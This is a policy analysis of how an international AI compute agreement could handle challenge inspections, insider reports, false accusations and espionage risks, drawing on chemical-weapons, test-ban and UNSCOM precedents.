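American officials insisted that the food was humanitarian. According to the Arms Control Association, press reports described a confidential document that promised 500,000 tons of food in exchange for the inspections. North Korea was short of food and would probably have received some of this aid anyway, so the full $300 million overstates what the visit cost.

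North Korea's news agency also boasted that the empty tunnel had put the United States in "an embarrassing position". But the visit removed a serious suspicion, and a verifier should subtract from *C* the value of clearing an innocent site. About five months passed between the talks of December 1998 and the visit. Such a delay would matter more under an AI agreement, because 2,000 hidden chips could complete more than twenty banned training runs in that time. Parties should therefore settle the right of access, and who pays, before anyone needs it.

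### Why a fixed trigger invites planting

Suppose the verifier announces that it will inspect whenever the probability reaches 10%. A rival can then calculate whether a planted report would meet that threshold. In the earlier example, picking sites with odd power readings could raise the probability for a planted report to 13%, enough to trigger an inspection every time.

Easy success would encourage the rival to plant more reports. If it doubled the number of false reports, the same combination of a report and a power rise would indicate only about a 7% chance of a violation. An inspection would no longer be justified, but a verifier still using last year's figures would keep sending inspectors. The verifier has to re-estimate the rate of planting as cases close. It should publish the kinds of evidence it considers, but not the weight it gives each.

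The verifier can also make its response less predictable. Parties may dislike that, because a verifier that won't say exactly what triggers an inspection could be hiding favouritism. The verifier could address this concern by recording its reasons at the time and showing them to an outside auditor a year later.

### Why the response should not follow reports too closely

Predictable inspections also endanger honest insiders. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study this in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. Their model has a principal who can intervene (here, the verifier), an agent who may misbehave (the host), and a monitor who sees what the agent does (the engineer). Nobody can verify the engineer's message, and the host can threaten to retaliate if inspectors come.

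A stripped-down version shows why this matters. Let *g* be what it is worth to the engineer to have told the truth. The verifier inspects with probability *s*₁ after a report and *s*₀ without one. The host threatens to do harm *r* to the engineer after any inspection. Reporting raises the chance of that harm by *s*₁ − *s*₀, so the threat silences the engineer only if

*r* > *g* ÷ (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

If the verifier inspects after every report and never otherwise, *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₀ is 0, and a threat slightly worse than *g* is enough. If *s*₁ is 75% and *s*₀ is 12.5%, the host has to threaten something 1.6 times as bad. It would also have to carry out the threat after inspections that the engineer had nothing to do with, or staff would stop believing it, and punishing loyal engineers hurts the host.

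Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal that responds too readily to reports shuts down the communication it depends on. It also follows that a lack of reports is hard to interpret, because the host may be complying or may have intimidated its staff into silence.

Unpredictable inspections protect an insider only if the host has no clue other than the inspection itself. If a leaked inventory list points to six people, the host can punish all six without waiting for inspectors.

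Severe penalties for the accused can also make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser with several potential victims. When the penalty far outweighs the benefit of the crime, having wronged one victim makes the abuser less willing to wrong another. Each victim is more willing to report if others seem likely to, so reports come to depend heavily on those expectations. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence while crime remains common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment.

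This result applies only partly here, because two engineers in the same data hall see the same racks, while the victims in the model have separate experiences. It still supports starting with modest penalties for a single undeclared cluster, because engineers might wait for a colleague to report first if the first confirmed report could lead to military strikes.

### What random inspections cost

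A verifier can raise *s*₀ by inspecting some sites that nobody has reported. For example, with 100 declared sites and four credible reports a year, the verifier could draw lots to choose three of the four reported sites and 12 of the other 96. A host that receives one of these 15 inspections can infer only a 20% chance that somebody reported its site, whereas it would be sure if the verifier inspected only reported sites.

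The scheme's expected losses are large. If 2% of unreported sites hide a cluster, each random inspection loses 0.8 *C* on average, so 12 of them lose 9.6 *C*. Skipping a reported site that has a 29% probability of hiding one loses another 1.9 *C*. Catching a violation is worth 9 *C*, so the scheme has to produce slightly more than one extra success a year to make up for these losses, either by deterring a violation or by prompting a report that an insider would otherwise have been too afraid to make.

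That may be a lot to ask, but a random visit that finds nothing should be a smaller loss than a fruitless challenge inspection, because it accuses nobody. If the loss were a third as large, the 12 visits would lose only about 1.8 *C* altogether. The verifier could also inspect all four reported sites along with the 12 random ones. The host would still see only a 25% chance that an informant had prompted any given visit. However, the host would then need a threat only 1.1 times as bad as *g*, so most of the protection in the formula would be lost. For an allegation as urgent as the engineer's, accepting that loss is probably better than leaving the decision to a lottery.

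### How existing treaties filter requests

Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which isn't in force yet, states request inspections and other states can stop them. An inspection under the Convention's *Article IX* goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to block it, whereas one under the test ban treaty needs its Executive Council's approval (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996).

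| Rule | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a request | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring system, technical information from states' own monitoring, or both |
| Vote | Three-quarters of all members can block it within 12 hours, if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention | At least 30 of 51 members must approve it within 96 hours |
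| Vote of the accuser and the accused | None | None |
| Arrival | At least 12 hours after the host receives the request | Within six days of the request |
| Penalty for abuse | The Council considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost | The accuser may have to pay for preparations, and may lose for a time its right to request inspections or sit on the Council |

The difference is largest when governments would rather not take sides. The chemical weapons Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, and Tucker points out that an absent member in effect votes for the inspection. If 11 members are absent, the inspection goes ahead. Absences have the opposite effect under the test ban treaty, where 22 are enough to stop an inspection.

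The engineer's message could support a request under the chemical weapons rules but not under the test ban treaty, which lists no human sources. The power meter might qualify under that treaty. Requiring technical evidence is a strong filter against planted reports, and it suits nuclear explosions because they shake the ground. An AI agreement with the same requirement would fail to cover forbidden research, because a witness may be the only evidence of it.

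Neither timetable suits a six-day training run. A chemical weapons inspection team can arrive quickly, but the host then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Including the 12 hours' notice, getting in could take five days.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. The voting rule and the financial penalty don't explain this, since Tucker calls a vote to block an inspection "extremely unlikely" and the penalty is mild. Governments have also had occasions to request one. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested an inspection after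 the 2018 Douma attack instead of launching airstrikes.

Tucker lists three things a government would consider before requesting an inspection: the politics of the moment, the need to protect its intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. The embarrassment of finding nothing, as in the Yinhe case, may be a fourth. Only the accuser faces these concerns, though every party would benefit from catching a violator.

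Leaving the procedure unused then makes the next request harder. The experts in 2002 already worried that it would lose its power to deter, and in 2021 Masterson was still calling on states to set a precedent. An AI agreement could avoid this by having the verifier carry out a few challenge inspections in the first year, at randomly chosen sites in each major party's territory. These would give the staff practice without anyone having to make an accusation.

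### The accused party's veto in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons rules, but Article X of their draft reverses the main rule by requiring consensus in the Executive Council before an inspection. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China. Neither Article X nor the articles on the Council and on disputes require an accused member to step aside, so if the engineer's data centre were in either country, that country's government could veto the inspection.

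The rest of the article is stricter than the chemical weapons rules. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and until it does, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors can't search private cars, and in one trial inspection dozens of vehicles drove out at a change of shift. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors from lists prepared in advance. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

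Article XII makes the veto more dangerous. It allows a party with "credible evidence" that another state is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement to sabotage or even bomb the hardware. The party is supposed to do this only as a last resort, but it does not need the Council's consent. So even if the inspection were vetoed, the agreement could still permit an airstrike by a government that believed the engineer.

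Simply removing the accused state's vote would not work in a Council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. A rival could use up all 20 inspections on planted reports, and Articles X and XI set no penalty for abusive requests. Two changes might help:

1. Each party gets a small number of inspections a year that nobody can block. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 a year, though only at declared sites. A state that wastes its quota on planted reports has fewer left for real suspicions.
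2. Beyond the quota, a panel from countries without large AI industries decides within 12 hours, and an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the panel object.

The United States and China might reject both, since Scher and colleagues designed the Council to reflect the power of those two countries. But if either country can refuse inspection, the other has little reason to trust the agreement. The draft does have one advantage over the chemical weapons rules, because its technical body can itself bring an analysis to the Council and no government has to act as accuser.

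### Penalties and rewards

Penalties for false reports should apply only when the verifier can show that the person knew the report was false. Penalising everyone whose report goes unconfirmed would also punish honest people. Suppose the host clears the hall before inspectors arrive in 30% of true cases. Under that rule, an honest engineer would face a 30% chance of punishment on top of any retaliation at home, and many engineers would keep quiet.

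Such penalties would deter some fabricators but would hardly deter a rival state, which can keep its agent out of reach. The state itself has to face consequences, and a fine won't be enough for a large one. Suspending its right to request inspections, as the test ban treaty allows, would hurt more. But if China or the United States lost that right for a year, the other could cheat more safely in that time. Taking away only part of the guilty state's inspection quota would do less damage to verification.

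Rewards raise the opposite problem. Paying only for confirmed reports, as Baker and colleagues suggest, greatly favours honest insiders but still gives other people a reason to invent reports. If the reward is $1 million, and inspectors confirm 60% of true reports and mistakenly confirm 1% of invented ones, a true report earns $600,000 on average. An invented one earns $10,000, and might take only an afternoon to write with a chatbot. Beri and Baker note that tips to the SEC, which pays awards, have increased dramatically. A verifier can discourage speculative reports by making them more work, for example by requiring a long interview in person before anyone qualifies for payment.

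Scher and colleagues mention payment only as an option, outside their draft's text, because governments may see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A host state would certainly describe a payment to the engineer that way, and a large one would make the engineer's allegation easier to dismiss.

Asylum can't wait until a report is confirmed, because the engineer is in danger as soon as the host suspects a leak. But if the right to stay depends on how useful the reports are, sources have a reason to embellish, as the CIA believed Curveball had done. The parties should give temporary refuge to anyone whom reporting has put at risk. They should then decide on permanent asylum by the danger the person would face at home, even if the report led inspectors to an empty hall, since that engineer might need asylum most.

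## Keep the reporting channel from being used for espionage

An engineer who can tell foreign officials about 2,000 hidden chips can also tell them how the laboratory makes those chips work together, which may be a valuable secret. Governments won't accept a reporting channel if they expect to lose such secrets through it. Four things could go wrong:

1. An insider passes on more than the violation, such as training code or details of a military project.
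2. Someone on the verifier's staff secretly works for a national intelligence service.
3. A foreign service finds out who has used the channel and recruits them.
4. The host state sends a dangle, a person who poses as a willing source on behalf of an intelligence service, to learn what the verifier knows or who has talked.

Leaks, disloyal inspectors and recruitment would hurt the host state, while dangles would hurt the verifier and the insiders who trusted it. The remedies also conflict. If the host can listen to every interview, it will lose few secrets, but no insider will report anything.

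### Why laboratories would worry

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The room regularly hosted talks on research, product plans and dealings with governments (Kanchwala, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, 2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors say the engineer had no right to enter the room and had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026).

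The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The charge is intercepting conversations, not espionage, and the engineer's Saudi nationality doesn't show that a government was involved. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

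In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips in Google's data centres and the software that coordinates thousands of them. An honest insider reporting an undeclared cluster might hold very similar documents, so a laboratory could not easily tell a whistleblower from a thief from the files alone.

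Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. A verifier that uses an entry log to confirm that an engineer was in the hall should remember that someone else may have scanned the engineer's badge.

### Hidden antennas in Iraq

Inspectors can also be spies. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, and Iraq repeatedly called it a cover for American espionage. In early 1999, American newspapers reported two eavesdropping operations that had used the inspections.

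UNSCOM's leaders knew about one of them. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector, suggested carrying commercial radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran the commission, approved this in 1996. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so their conversations could help locate him as well as the weapons. In March 1998 the United States took over, using automatic equipment that sent the recordings to its eavesdropping service, the National Security Agency (NSA).

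American officials confirmed this operation in January 1999, after denying that they used such intelligence for American purposes. They said they had given the commission everything relevant to its work and that anything else they learned was a bonus, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Press reports said the information had also helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes (Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). The American officials said the material they had kept was of little value against the Iraqi government.

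The other operation was more damaging because UNSCOM had not agreed to it. The commission had cameras at many of the more than 300 sites it monitored, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, a chain of radio relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas inside to intercept Iraqi military communications, and had placed some stations near important military links. One inspector said the commission had no interest in these communications, which covered matters like troop rotations.

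Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Charles Duelfer, the commission's American deputy head, but neither Ekeus nor his successor, Richard Butler. In January a senior American official had told reporters that nobody on the UN teams was an American agent. In March spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat that denial, and one said he could neither confirm nor deny the spying. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians had often taken the stations apart and should have found anything odd. His objection is fair, but a radio relay is also a good place to hide an antenna. Because the sources were anonymous, the refusal to repeat the denial is probably the best public evidence that they were right.

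Officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspections, but thought the spying was unlikely to be discovered. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were listening from the UN's offices. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA for an explanation, but did not get one.

Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff had left before the December air strikes, so the spying revelations did not end the inspections. But they made it harder for UNSCOM to return. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, not experts on loan from governments (Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors first entered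 Iraq in November 2002. Iraq worked on banned missiles while inspectors were away, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. Iraq's own refusal to admit inspectors, rather than the spying, caused much of the delay in their return.

### What Iran says the IAEA leaked

Iran accused the IAEA of something similar in June 2025. An Iranian news agency quoted an intelligence source as saying the IAEA had secretly given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated (TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*). Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents.

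Two days later, Iranian media published some of the material. Iran International describes emails in Hebrew and a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Rafael Grossi for a meeting. Grossi now leads the agency but did not work for it in 2016, when he was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, so the letter is very weak evidence that the IAEA leaked anything. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, wrote that some of the documents were public records of Grossi's visits. A confidential Iranian letter found in an Israeli file would be much better evidence. Even then, Iran would have to show that the IAEA had supplied it, because Israel took a large archive from Tehran in 2018.

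The IAEA had itself complained, before Iran published anything, that Iran had collected and analysed highly classified agency documents, which raised "serious concerns" about Iran's cooperation (*Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*). Grossi also said that the material Iran had seized seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency monitors (The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*). Neither statement addresses the charge that somebody leaked Iran's letters. Both sides could be right, because an intelligence service could have stolen the agency's files while an official was also leaking them.

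Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the documents appeared, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency's work stay confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

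Iran's main stated reason is therefore the threat of bombing, not the alleged leak, but that threat makes any leak more dangerous. The agency still doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. A government that expects air strikes has reason to hide such a location even from honest inspectors, because anyone who obtained their notes could use them to choose targets. Host governments would have the same fear under the MIRI draft, which permits attacks on illegal AI hardware as a last resort.

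### Protected by the treaty, a crime at home

A treaty might protect the engineer's message even if the host country's law treats it as espionage. The laws of the United States and China matter most here.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Giving state secrets to foreigners | Up to 10 years; up to life, or death in some cases, for passing defence secrets to a foreign government or its agents | Usually 5 to 10 years; up to life or death in the gravest cases |
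| Giving trade secrets to foreigners | Up to 15 years if the person means or knows it will help a foreign government | Up to 5 years, and more in serious cases |
| Who decides what was secret | Officials classify documents, but a jury decides whether they relate to national defence | Secrecy authorities, whose opinion courts usually accept |
| Exceptions for reporting wrongdoing | Certain American officials, including inspectors general and members of Congress; for trade secrets, also lawyers | None for reports to a foreign body |

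The main legal risk for an American engineer at a purely commercial data centre would be the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Under the MIRI draft, insiders' reports would go to both the American and Chinese governments, so a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knew a foreign government would benefit. In 2016 Congress gave immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only if they go to American officials or a lawyer, so the immunity would not cover disclosure to an international verifier.

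Chinese law covers more information than American law and gives an insider less warning. The state secrets law, which China revised in 2024, extends to science, technology and the economy. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has also covered unclassified documents and data that bear on national security or interests. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years over the sale of a database about China's oil industry. Officials reportedly classified the database only after the sale. An engineer in Shenzhen could therefore go to prison for disclosing an inventory list that carried no secrecy stamp. An American engineer can judge the legal risk better but might face a longer sentence for disclosing the same list.

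Freeing insiders from confidentiality contracts, as the MIRI draft does, would not solve this, because a prosecutor doesn't need a contract. Each party would have to change its criminal law so that:

1. The verifier's intake officers may lawfully receive specified information about violations, even if the host has classified it or does so later.
2. Exceptions for reporting a crime cover reports to the verifier.
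3. Prosecutors can't use a substitute charge, such as unauthorised computer access, for copying a document that the treaty lets an insider submit.
4. An independent panel decides whether a report went beyond the permitted limits.

Signing the treaty might not be enough to make these changes. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. China's legislature would have to amend its statutes. Legislatures can also narrow what negotiators agreed to. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that no sample inspectors took in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory.

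A government that has arrested the engineer can also ignore the panel. Before insiders send anything that could identify them, the verifier should therefore tell them which protections each country has enacted.

### Limiting what insiders hand over

Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on what a protected report may contain. An insider could describe a violation in general terms and give the verifier enough information to investigate. The report could not include copies of models, training data or code unless the transfer used technology that kept their contents confidential.

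A size limit would help enforce this for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. If the channel accepted at most 10 megabytes per report, a thief would need 100,000 reports to send the whole model. The limit would not stop the theft of ideas, since a valuable new training method might fit on one page. A verifier depends most on insiders to detect violations of the research rules, but an accurate description of such a violation may reveal the secret method itself. The insider could instead name the project and the people, say what the method achieved, and leave inspectors to examine the method at the laboratory.

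The rules should also explicitly allow inventories, delivery notes and photographs of hardware. Otherwise the host could call the engineer's inventory list "data" and prosecute.

Baker and colleagues describe a way for employees to read and check a laboratory's declarations without giving the verifier a copy. The laboratory loads its code and its records of computer use onto a single computer. An employee reads the parts related to their work while a representative of each side watches without being able to see the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, which it uses to check that the files match the laboratory's other declarations.

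The employee can still memorise what they read, and the laboratory could secretly program the computer to record which pages they opened. The verifier might instead supply the computer, let the laboratory examine it beforehand, and destroy its storage in front of both representatives afterwards. Every session should last the same length of time, as with visits to the verifier's office.

Agreed interview questions also protect the host because loyal employees can tell the host if an interviewer starts asking for trade secrets. But the employer will also expect employees who did reveal something to describe their interviews, and those employees will have to lie convincingly to a boss. A rule against debriefing staff after interviews would be hard to enforce, though it would at least give the verifier grounds for a complaint.

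### Inspectors who also work for someone else

Governments lent and paid for nearly all of UNSCOM's staff, while UNMOVIC hired most of its own and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries. UNMOVIC found that this variety made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of pursuing a hidden agenda. But a UN contract doesn't change someone's loyalties, and recruiting from more countries gives more intelligence services a chance to place somebody. Recruiting widely can also be difficult because expertise is concentrated. Few countries had experts in making biological weapons, and for an AI agreement, many of the people who can interpret training code would come from American or Chinese companies.

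Dividing information into compartments, so that each person sees only what their job requires, reduces the damage one spy can do. Suppose that 2% of the verifier's staff secretly report to a national service. If 30 people can open the engineer's file, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them is a spy, compared with 10% if only five people can open it.

Compartments can also hide misconduct. If Gellman's sources are right, the antennas stayed secret inside UNSCOM because one American deputy knew about them and the two chairmen did not. When the United States took over the scanner operation in 1998, it let only Butler and Duelfer see the results, so other inspectors could not judge them. Each compartment should include people from at least two rival countries, and an auditor should be able to inspect any compartment.

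Access logs record who opened which file. They deter careless snooping and narrow the search after a leak, but a spy who opens only the files their job requires will leave a normal log. The logs also show who is handling the engineer's case, so a spy would want to read them. The verifier could give each reader a slightly different version of a summary so that a leaked copy could be traced to one person, but this fails if the spy paraphrases the summary.

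Equipment also needs checking. UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors should own their equipment where they can, rather than depend on a few generous governments. Baker and colleagues borrow two practices from the IAEA. Inspectors read the devices' records on site, under the owner's supervision, and the owner may examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions. If 10 of 250 power meters contained hidden receivers and the owner took apart 25, it would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only one meter contained a receiver, the chance would be 10%. Reading records on site would slow the meter check required for a six-day training run, so the parties would have to choose between speed and secrecy or agree on an encrypted link that both could inspect.

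### Recruiters and dangles

An engineer who has reported a violation is an attractive target for recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, because the engineer has access and has already broken the employer's trust. The service could threaten to reveal the report unless the engineer also supplied training code, or it could offer money, as the United States openly does for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

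The best protection is to keep insiders' names from governments and to let only two or three of the verifier's officers know who each insider is. The verifier should also tell every insider at the start that it will never ask for weights or code. If someone claiming to be from the verifier later asks for them, the insider will know the person is an impostor or is breaking the rules.

Dangles are harder to defend against, because even professional intelligence services have missed them. When the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected in 1987, he told the CIA that nearly all the Cubans it considered its agents were really working for Havana. A verifier with a few interviewers is unlikely to do better by relying on intuition.

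A host's dangle could tell a made-up story about hidden chips and then ask whether a colleague has said the same. Even a reply of "yes, we've heard that" would show that somebody had talked. Or the host could send five loyal employees with false stories about five different halls and see which hall the inspectors visited. The host would learn what kind of story persuades the verifier, and could make sure its real cluster didn't match that kind of story.

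Interviewers should therefore never confirm that another source exists. Random inspections also help, since a visit to one of the five halls might be unrelated to the story. These precautions make the verifier seem cold to an honest engineer who wants to know whether anyone believes them. The verifier can still promise to acknowledge every report and to say when it has closed the case.

A state that complies with the treaty might still send a dangle to test whether the verifier can keep a secret, so discovering one doesn't prove that the host is hiding chips. The verifier should record the attempt and keep judging the site by the other evidence.

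### Who should do the spying?

None of these safeguards would work if the verifier ran spies of its own, because every host would then treat its inspectors as intelligence officers. Baker and colleagues would leave espionage to national agencies. States have spent decades building these agencies, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. States already live with each other's spying, but an international body allowed to spy would be a new threat to all of them. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones that have an interest in exposing violations. For example, a third country might trust the United States to detect Chinese violations and China to detect American ones.

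But the verifier would then depend on what those agencies chose to share. Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts of the Iraqi conversations, but the NSA supplied only partial ones after it took over. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans eventually let them look at the raw material at the NSA's headquarters. The NSA may have had good reasons to protect its methods, but UNSCOM could not tell whether it was also withholding evidence about weapons. An agency might also keep quiet about a violation to protect a spy, or because its government wanted good relations with the host at the time. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a third-party verifier would lack the major powers' intelligence, and say only that sharing may help.

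Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, tried to reduce the danger of relying on intelligence agencies. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, he said that UNMOVIC should receive intelligence but give nothing in return. One specialist would receive it all and assess it critically, since there was "almost as much disinformation around the world" as valid information. The agency that supplied it would decide whether inspectors could use it, and Blix would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency.

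Some information still flows back to intelligence agencies, since Blix conceded that inspectors may have to tell them what interests them. If the verifier asked an American agency for pictures of one Chinese data centre, the agency could guess that somebody had reported it. The verifier should ask about a dozen sites at once to hide which one was reported. Blix's rule also lets a supplier of information stop inspectors from acting on it, so the verifier should record every refusal and look for the same facts elsewhere.

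Blix observed that defectors went to governments, not to UNMOVIC. A working reporting channel could bring insiders directly to the verifier, which could then compare their accounts with what intelligence agencies told it.
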